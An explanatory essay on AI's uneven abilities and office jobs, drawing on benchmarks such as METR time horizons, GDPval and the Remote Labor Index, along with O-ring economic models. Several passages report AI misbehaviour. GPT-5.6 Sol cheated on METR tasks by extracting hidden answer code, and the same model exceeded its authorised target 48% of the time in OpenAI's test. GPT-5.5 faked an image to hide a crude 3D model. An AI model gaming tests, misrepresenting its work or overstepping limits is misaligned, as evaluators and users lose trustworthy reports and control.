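AI models are jagged partly because some facts hardly appear in the enormous amounts of text they learn from. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a theoretical result by Kalai and Vempala that a model whose confidence matches the statistics of its training text must make up answers about rare facts at some minimum rate. Kalai and colleagues later argued that the usual training and testing methods make this worse by rewarding a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Office work depends on rare facts, such as what a particular client agreed to last March, which is probably not in any training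 text.

AI models are also jagged partly because some skills are easier for developers to reward than others. Much of the recent progress in maths and programming comes from letting a model attempt a problem many times and reinforcing whatever worked. This is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof or a piece of code. There is no comparable check for whether an email was tactful. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) argues that training for coding and maths doesn't guarantee that a model will write clearly, which may help explain why many leading models produce grammatical English that is oddly hard to read.

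Vision is a well-documented weakness of AI models. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine, or 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which did very well on reasoning and coding tests, solved 3.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

But models do well on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tested judgements about where objects are in space. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer to another, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%. On questions that involved a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another one, the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

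Some of the visual weakness should go away as models grow. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the error rates of five series of models and extended them to unlimited model size and image detail. In 72% of the fits for perception tasks, the projected error rate fell to almost zero. In 20%, it levelled off at 20% or more, which suggests that size alone won't fix the remaining errors in those cases.

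Missing workplace context is another obstacle, though I doubt it should count as jaggedness. A model may not know which version of the budget the finance director prefers, but neither would a brilliant analyst on her first morning. Altman seems to expect models to get this context. He told CNBC that AI would "very soon" run in the background all the time with access to all of a user's context, and that he couldn't read every document or Slack thread at OpenAI. If he's right, this obstacle could shrink without the models becoming any smarter, at least in firms that write things down.

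Models can also be inconsistent, answering the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on another. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked each model the same 226 questions about satellite images three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193 of them, wrong every time on 20, and inconsistent on the other 13. GPT-6 Luna, which performed much worse, was inconsistent on 100. Asking again helps more with a model like GPT-6 Luna than with one like Claude Opus 5.5, which mostly repeats its mistakes.

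Rewording a question, like repeating it, can change whether a model answers correctly. On a set of school arithmetic problems, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that the typical model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had originally got right. It also solved at least one rewording of 64% of those it had got wrong.

### GDPval and the "small tasks"

When Faber challenged Altman about OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 outperformed professionals across 44 occupations, he was referring to results on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. To build the test, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From these they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted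 by importance and frequency.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task asks for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and often comes with files attached. The full set has 1,320 tasks, with at least 30 per occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

For those 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits. Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. The time required and the disagreement help explain why professional work is harder to use as a training signal than code.

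The best model in that first round, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Results varied a lot by occupation, and in some occupations every model scored low, so a good average doesn't mean a model does well in all 44.

A win rate also says little about time saved until somebody adds the cost of checking. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

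T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, H the time to do the task unaided, and w the model's win rate. For GPT-5, w was 39%, R was 109 minutes and H was 404 minutes. The model itself needed only about four and a half minutes, 90 times less than the expert. But T comes to about 360 minutes, so she saves roughly a tenth of her time. At a win rate of 80%, with the same reviewing time, T would fall to about 194 minutes, and more than half of that would be checking. The calculation leaves out the time that firms already spend checking people's work, which makes the model look worse than it should. It also leaves out the cost of disasters. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic if someone had used them in real life.

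Altman's correction that these were "small tasks" is partly right, but "small" is an odd word for them. Half of the 220 published tasks would take an expert five hours or more, and the longest would take 100. Models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. The tasks are all limited, though, because somebody else has already done part of the job. The request specifies what to produce and includes the files. The model can't ask anyone questions, and it submits its work once, with no chance to revise it afterwards.

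To test how much the context in GDPval's instructions matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it couldn't work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. A first-year analyst at a bank does much of her job before the point where a GDPval task begins.

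It's hard to say how the newest models would do on GDPval, because OpenAI has lately emphasised other tests. It reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, focused instead on computer use, including a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software. For the next model, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "professional outputs that match industry standards".

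AI models did less well in an outside test by the research group Epoch AI, which gave six of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That is one small employer's standard, but the six included the two models that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

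### Humanity's First Exam

The best recent evidence that strong models are still uneven comes from Google. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues describe models' failures on such questions as part of a "jagged frontier", a phrase they trace to the consultant study and to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI.

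The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

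Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the drop. If a model is right 96% of the time and its errors are scattered at random, it will get four answers in a row right 0.96⁴ of the time, or 85%. At 98%, the figure is 92%. So the consistency score is mainly a different way of counting the same few errors. It is more relevant to a firm that wants to automate a process with nobody checking than to one where an employee looks at each answer anyway.

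Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with questions about text or symbols, which suggests that the models often misread the image in the first place.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries in May or June 2026 and reviewers found the failure absurd, a criterion they call "shock value". Because the questions weren't chosen at random, the exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy things in general. It does show that some of the failures persisted in November, in models released after the researchers chose the questions. It is unclear how much these failures matter for office jobs. Few people count mugs for a living, but many have to read scanned invoices and badly labelled charts.

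### What would count against the idea

If the same tasks were hard for models and people, models wouldn't be jagged, just better or worse than people overall. In at least one area, the tasks that are hard for each do partly overlap. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems that required inferring the most likely explanation. Across the problems, human and model accuracy had a correlation of 0.67 after adjusting for question length. On problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, people's accuracy was only 48.7%. A manager could therefore predict a model's mistakes on such problems fairly well from her own sense of what is difficult.

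Jaggedness would also matter less if models had different weaknesses, since a firm could use one where another fails. The evidence on this conflicts. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested programming in unfamiliar code, and the scores of its two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with each ahead on some. But *CogGym* (2026), which gives models experiments from research on human thinking, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to diverge from human answers on the same experiments, so switching supplier wouldn't help much there. I suspect that combining models is more useful in programming, partly because tests can often show which model's code is correct.

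Some apparent weaknesses may come from the set-up around a model rather than the model itself. EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different set-up. Someone who saw only the first score might have called the model jagged, though much of the problem was how it was connected to the puzzles.

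The greater danger is that people can use "jagged" to explain any result. They can call a model jagged when it fails at a task, then say the frontier has moved when it succeeds a year later. Used this way, the word only means that the model failed at something somebody thought was easy, which can't explain why an analyst kept her job. To explain that, someone has to name a task that models do badly beforehand, measure how badly they do it, and then check whether jobs that depend on it hold up better than jobs that don't. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did the first two of these for a single problem. Altman has done at least the first, by naming the supervision of long, complex tasks. His explanation would be weakened if models learned to do that reliably and firms kept hiring juniors.

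## Can AI models now carry long, complex work without a person?

Altman told CNBC that models don't do "long-term, complex task supervision well at all". He could have meant that they lose track of what they are doing partway through a long task, or that they are bad at overseeing work, which means noticing that a figure is wrong, deciding what to do next and judging when the result is good enough. By December 2026, models had become much better at long tasks that a computer can score. They were still poor at overseeing work, though better than a year earlier.

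### How METR times people and models

Most of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep working. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

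METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives less influence to one very slow person. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

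p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80% success. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so a model still fails a fair number of short tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply that b is about 0.8. A firm that wants a model to process invoices unsupervised cares more about the high-success end of the curve than about the 50% point. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute, but this is only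 a rough guess. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

A model with a 50% success rate can still be consistent on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could safely hand over the first group if she knew beforehand which tasks were in it, but usually she doesn't.

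### From two hours to a working week

| Model | METR estimate | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | not given here |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | not given here |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | not given here |

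Horizons have grown faster than well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this guess already felt much too conservative. The November figure of about a working week is close to the top of her January range.

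The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

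METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, citing The Information for this and for the GPT-6 Astra result. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test task.

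An outside reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

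Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In 2023, Altman described AI as progressing from one-minute tasks to hour-long ones. Much of that early progress was in the range where longer tasks were barely harder, which may help explain why his description made whole jobs look closer than they were.

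### Why software tasks may not represent office work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day's work in any job. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to score. The professionals METR times also start with no background knowledge of the project, like a new employee or contractor, and someone who already knows it would often finish sooner. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

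The November update includes some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. The researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few tasks of this kind to work out a reliable doubling time for judgement.

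Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Google has published similar internal data. The writer and investor Ramez Naam compared both companies' figures with METR's trend. According to Faisal, Naam estimated that the horizon for real work at 80% success was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that estimates based on METR's tests would be 41 times longer for Google's model and 33 times for OpenAI's.

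These ratios are rough. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities, and some critics replied that this index might be the wrong measure or that some of the employees' tasks might have been impossible. Employees may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would keep the success rate down. Still, somebody wanted these tasks done, at companies that know how to use AI. Epoch AI's disappointing results on its own work tasks support the same conclusion.

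### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests more directly whether AI can replace a person a client would otherwise pay. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built it from 240 real freelance projects. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, and represent more than 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI.

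An agent has to produce the finished work from the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The July results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2.

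Some of the rise came from a better set-up. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. The first agent kept revising until the critic approved the work or it reached the spending limit, which was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had always spent the full $150, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $600 for the professionals. Fable 5 often spent less, but the $950 leaves out the cost of having someone separate the 38 acceptable projects from the 202 others.

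The models' success rate on these projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided that time horizons are a poor measure of this kind of work. Agents completed some digital art and programming in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. This is good evidence that AI is jagged, but it doesn't fit the "long-term" part of Altman's complaint very well, because length wasn't the main obstacle.

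The evidence better supports Altman's point about supervision. To save money, the researchers built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on earlier models, but it then overrated the newer ones. People had accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3% of Opus 4.8's, while the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. To judge a project properly, an agent has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, and agents are still bad at that. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, so anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed that the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

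The index includes little of the routine administration that junior office employees do, and its projects are unusually easy to hand over. Brand and Burnham reviewed it alongside GDPval and a third test in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expect models with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but they argue that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole digital job.

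### What Altman said in Abu Dhabi

On 2 November 2026, Altman told an oil industry conference in Abu Dhabi that AI had mostly been unable to do a lot of white-collar jobs, but "now it mostly can do a lot of parts of that". He also said AI was mostly less smart than the smartest scientists at the start of the year and was now mostly smarter, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026). OpenAI announced partnerships with the Emirati technology group G42 and Abu Dhabi's state oil company at the same event, so Altman had a reason to make the technology sound impressive.

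Altman's comparison with the start of the year covers ten months, and some of the progress came before his June interview. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons would grow about 2.6 times in the five months between his two appearances, from GPT-5.6 Sol's 11 hours to about 30. Given how uncertain both figures are, that is not far from the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

Models may also have become safer to leave unsupervised. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their instructions when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards it uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is OpenAI's own test and covers one kind of misbehaviour, but a human supervisor would otherwise have to watch for it.

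Real work at OpenAI seems to have changed less. Naam finds that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply. So Altman could accurately tell an audience in November that AI could do many more things than in January, even though his staff still couldn't rely on it for most tasks longer than 15 minutes.

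The words "parts of" are largely consistent with Altman's June position. A junior analyst's job also has parts, and someone has to decide which ones to give to a model, check the results and combine them. The tasks he had called "small" in June were bigger and more numerous by November, but he still didn't say AI could do the whole job.

However, he had partly changed his reason for keeping people in charge. In June, he said that models couldn't supervise complex work well, but better models could make that reason out of date. In Abu Dhabi, he stressed that human judgement and accountability must remain central, and that "there should not be a handoff to AI". This is a view about what people ought to do, and a firm under pressure to cut costs may not share it.

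### Do the gaps only delay job losses?

If models keep improving at their weak points, jaggedness may only delay the job losses that Altman once expected. Those losses could come even if models stay as jagged as they are now. A model could remain far better at maths than at tact and still replace a first-year analyst, if its tact became as good as the analyst's.

People at Anthropic have been much more willing than Altman to expect large job losses. Dario Amodei has forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030, which leaves several years for the remaining gaps in capability to close. Chris Olah gave no date in his warning at the Vatican, which Axios presented as a continuation of Amodei's warnings. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, was less certain about the outcome. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), he described the jump in the Remote Labor Index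 as a contest between expanding AI capability and expanding human comparative advantage, meaning the work that people are still relatively better at.

METR's trend gives this objection some support. If a model's 50% horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028, which is well within Amodei's five years.

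The much shorter horizons that Naam finds for real work don't by themselves refute this. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. The speed of improvement on real work matters more. Amodei could still be right if it keeps pace with METR's tests, but if it is much slower, as Naam finds for June to October, the protection could last many years. Four months of data from one company are too little to show which is more likely.

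Programming should provide an early test of whether jobs disappear as the gaps in AI's abilities close, because AI has improved most there. In late May 2026, Axios reported that software engineering vacancies on the job site Indeed were up more than 18% over a year, while vacancies overall were down 4.3%. This suggests that jobs don't disappear as soon as the gaps start to close. But the French statistics office found that programming employment had fallen in both France and the United States, mostly among new entrants. Firms may want more engineers who can direct AI and fewer beginners.

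Those who think the protection will last can reply that new gaps appear as old ones close. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, the AI judge agreed with people about the early models but overrated the later ones. More capable models may produce bad work that is harder to recognise, so the person checking it would need more skill than before. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when METR tested it, so the result depended on how METR's staff treated the suspicious attempts.

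Context is a weaker reason to expect people to stay, because models may soon be able to read anything firms write down. It also does little to protect junior employees, who used to learn it by doing simple tasks that firms can now give to a model.

Accountability is different because better models don't remove the need for it, though laws and contracts could. A client who loses money on bad advice wants a person or a firm to answer for it, however good the software was. But accountability doesn't require many people, which is a problem for Altman's argument about entry-level jobs. A bank that wants a human name on every credit memo can put the same senior manager's name on fifty of them.

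## Why would a few weak spots keep a person in the job?

Altman linked the survival of jobs to AI's uneven abilities without explaining why a firm would keep paying someone a salary when AI could do most of the work. Economists had a possible explanation long before ChatGPT. In weak-link work, where one bad step spoils the whole, a person who gets the hardest step right can be worth a great deal even if AI does everything else. But that person may be able to do the hardest step of what used to be several people's jobs, so the argument supports a continuing human role more strongly than it supports the same number of jobs.

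### Kremer's O-ring model

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, but it exploded in 1986 because the weather at launch was too cold for the rubber seals called O-rings. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, borrowed the name for a model of work in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product.

Kremer gives each worker a quality q between 0 and 1. It is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, after she has done her task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and wrecks the product the other 5%. Leaving out machinery and the size of the firm, the expected value of the product is

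V = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is its value if all n tasks go perfectly.

Because the qualities multiply, doing one task better is worth more when the other tasks go well. Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks. The investment bank's other staff make few mistakes, so the bank has more to lose from a careless secretary and will pay more for a careful one. By the same reasoning, a careful person on the remaining step becomes more valuable as AI gets better at its share of the work.

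### A job with ten steps

Suppose preparing a credit report at a bank takes ten steps. AI gets each of the first nine right 95% of the time, but it gets the tenth, deciding whether to believe the borrower's sales forecast, right only 60% of the time. A person gets that step right 98% of the time.

AI alone produces a sound report about 38% of the time (0.95⁹ × 0.60). If the person does the tenth step, that rises to about 62% (0.95⁹ × 0.98), a gain of 24 percentage points. If AI improves to 99% on the other nine steps, the gain from having the person grows to 35 percentage points.

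| AI on steps 1–9 | AI on step 10 | Sound reports, AI alone | Sound reports, person on step 10 | Person adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 37.8% | 61.8% | 24.0 points |
| 99% | 60% | 54.8% | 89.5% | 34.7 points |
| 99% | 95% | 86.8% | 89.5% | 2.7 points |

If a sound report is worth $1,000 to the bank and a faulty one is worth nothing, the person adds $240 a report at first and $347 once AI has improved on the other steps. The bank will pay someone to do the tenth step as long as it costs less than that. But if AI reaches 95% on the tenth step too, the person adds only $27 a report, and the bank may decide to let AI do the step and accept the loss.

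The example assumes that one poor step can spoil the whole report. If each step instead contributed a tenth of the report's value by itself, the person would add only 3.8 points, however good AI was at the rest. Office work includes both kinds of task. One wrong figure can get a loan application rejected, but a newsletter with one dull paragraph is still usable.

The calculation also assumes, as Kremer does, that errors are independent. Real errors often cluster, for instance when AI misreads the request at the start and carries the mistake through later steps. Clustering among the first nine steps makes the person more valuable. If those steps always succeeded or failed together, AI would get them all right 95% of the time instead of 63%, and the person would add 36 points.

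A more important assumption is that nobody catches and repairs a bad step. Kremer supposes that two mediocre advertising copywriters can't replace one good one, which is reasonable for people. It is less safe to assume this of AI, because running a model again costs so little. If software could reliably tell a good tenth step from a bad one, the bank could give AI three tries. At least one would succeed 93.6% of the time if the tries were independent, and the person's contribution would fall from 24 points to under 3. But nobody can test a sales forecast the way programmers test code, and a strong model may well make the same mistake on each try.

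### Applying the model to AI

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to Kremer's model. When AI takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the steps. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours she spends on it, or ah/n. Once machines do k of the tasks at quality θ, she can bring each remaining task up to ah/(n − k). Output rises if

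θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k) > (ah/n)^n

If five of a job's ten tasks are automated, the worker has twice as long for each of the other five, so output rises as long as the machines are more than half as good as she was. This depends on quality doubling when time doubles. Someone who is already right 98% of the time has little room to improve, so the effect should be strongest in work that people currently rush.

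Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of AI exposure, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other like this. Pay can even rise while machines take over part of a job, though the worker may not get all of the gain. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, points out that once full automation looks credible, a worker's contribution may be more valuable, but her employer may also have a better alternative to employing her.

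Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once or none, even if AI improves smoothly. So a few years with little automation are weak evidence that a job is safe.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply weak links to the whole economy. Their model is about the quantity of each task that gets done, where Kremer's is about quality. They assume that doing more of one task can only partly make up for doing less of another, so the scarcest task limits total output. In one simple version of their formula,

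1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀

where Y is total output and Y₁ to Y₁₀ are the amounts of ten tasks. If each amount is 10, Y is 1. Make nine of the tasks ten times faster and Y rises to 5.3. Make them a thousand times faster and it reaches 9.9, but it can never exceed 10 while people do the last task at the old speed.

When Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second simulation, in which the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links. These preliminary growth results don't forecast employment in any occupation, but they suggest that very capable AI could coexist for decades with people doing essential work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that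 inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### One person covering five former jobs

Suppose the tenth step of the credit report takes a tenth of an analyst's working time, and briefing the AI and collecting its output takes another tenth. Each report then needs a fifth of the human time it did before. If the bank wants the same number of reports, one analyst can do the work of five.

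The number of people employed is

N = N₀ × s × (Y/Y₀)

where N₀ is the original number, s is the share of the old working time that each unit of output still needs from a person, and Y/Y₀ is output compared with before. With 100 analysts, s at one fifth and unchanged output, N is 20. The bank would need to sell five times as many reports to keep all 100, which depends on how much demand grows when costs fall. Every report still has a person behind it, so Altman could be right that people stay "at the center" while four-fifths of the analysts lose their positions or never get them.

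The times from OpenAI's GDPval test give a more realistic value for s. With GPT-5, experts would still have needed about 88% of their original time, so 88 experts could do the work of 100. If the win rate were 80% and checking took the same time, 47 experts would be enough.

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, makes a similar calculation for execution, which is producing a first version such as a draft or an estimate, and evaluation, which is judging whether that version is right. Gan assumes that people will keep some of the evaluation however good AI becomes, because somebody has to certify the work and be liable for it. In one illustration, people keep half of the evaluation. If AI took over all the execution as well, an occupation that was 60% execution would need a quarter of its workers for the same output, and one that was 40% execution would need 43%.

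Gan finds that American employment has grown more slowly in execution-heavy white-collar occupations in every period since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022. Most of the difference is between broad families of occupations. Something other than generative AI must explain the slower growth in at least the earlier years.

Firms also have an obvious reason to invest in automating the last human step. Imas imagines a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker still has 19 other tasks, the firm saves a little of her time, but if it is her last task, the firm saves her whole salary. Weak-link jobs could therefore look secure for years and then disappear quickly. The incentive to automate the last task is strongest where the firm hasn't already combined jobs, since a bank that has merged five analysts' jobs into one has only one salary left to save.

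### The cost of checking

AI saves no labour if checking its work takes as long as doing it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds up the same costs as the GDPval calculation: the AI, the checking and the redoing of failures. If the checker catches every error, using AI pays when

C_AI + C_check < p × C_person

where p is AI's success rate and C_person is the cost of having a person do the task unaided. With GPT-5's times on GDPval, the break-even success rate is about 28%. A small improvement on either side of such a threshold can move a worker abruptly from never using AI to using it every time, or from checking its work to trusting it.

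How much a person has to check also depends on where the weak spot falls in the sequence of tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, she has to check only the draft. If she builds the analysis herself, she has to check both the data the AI fetched and the report it drafted.

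Say that each check takes 30 minutes and building the analysis takes her 20. Keeping that step adds up to 50 minutes of her time, so she may hand it over even though she does it better than AI. A firm likewise won't necessarily keep a person on every step that people do better. Someone who is only slightly better than AI is more at risk than someone on a step where AI fails 40% of the time, because dealing with that many failures would take longer than the extra check.

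Demirer and colleagues find some evidence of this in how people use Anthropic's models. AI does neighbouring steps together more often than chance would predict, and it is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the steps on either side. It does fewer of the steps that suit it when those steps are scattered. The researchers had a language model guess the order of the steps for some of the data, but the pattern also appears in business processes that practitioners ordered themselves.

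AI can produce drafts faster than people can check them. Gan gives an example in which software can check a fifth of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If AI doubles the volume and the number of checkers stays the same, the share checked falls to 40%. The firm could hire more checkers, which would be good for employment, or let more work go out unchecked.

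*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competition pushes firms towards the second choice, because the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it. The weak step then keeps a person in the job only if the firm suffers when that step goes wrong. A bank that holds a loan until the borrower repays it has a stronger reason to pay for checking than a broker who earns a fee and passes the loan on.

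### Can the firm split the job?

One analyst can cover five former jobs only if the bank can collect the leftover work of five people and give it to one of them. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), the deciding factor is the cost of doing this. In a weak bundle, a firm can cheaply separate the tasks that AI does from the rest, so the human role shrinks. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so AI helps a person who still does the whole job.

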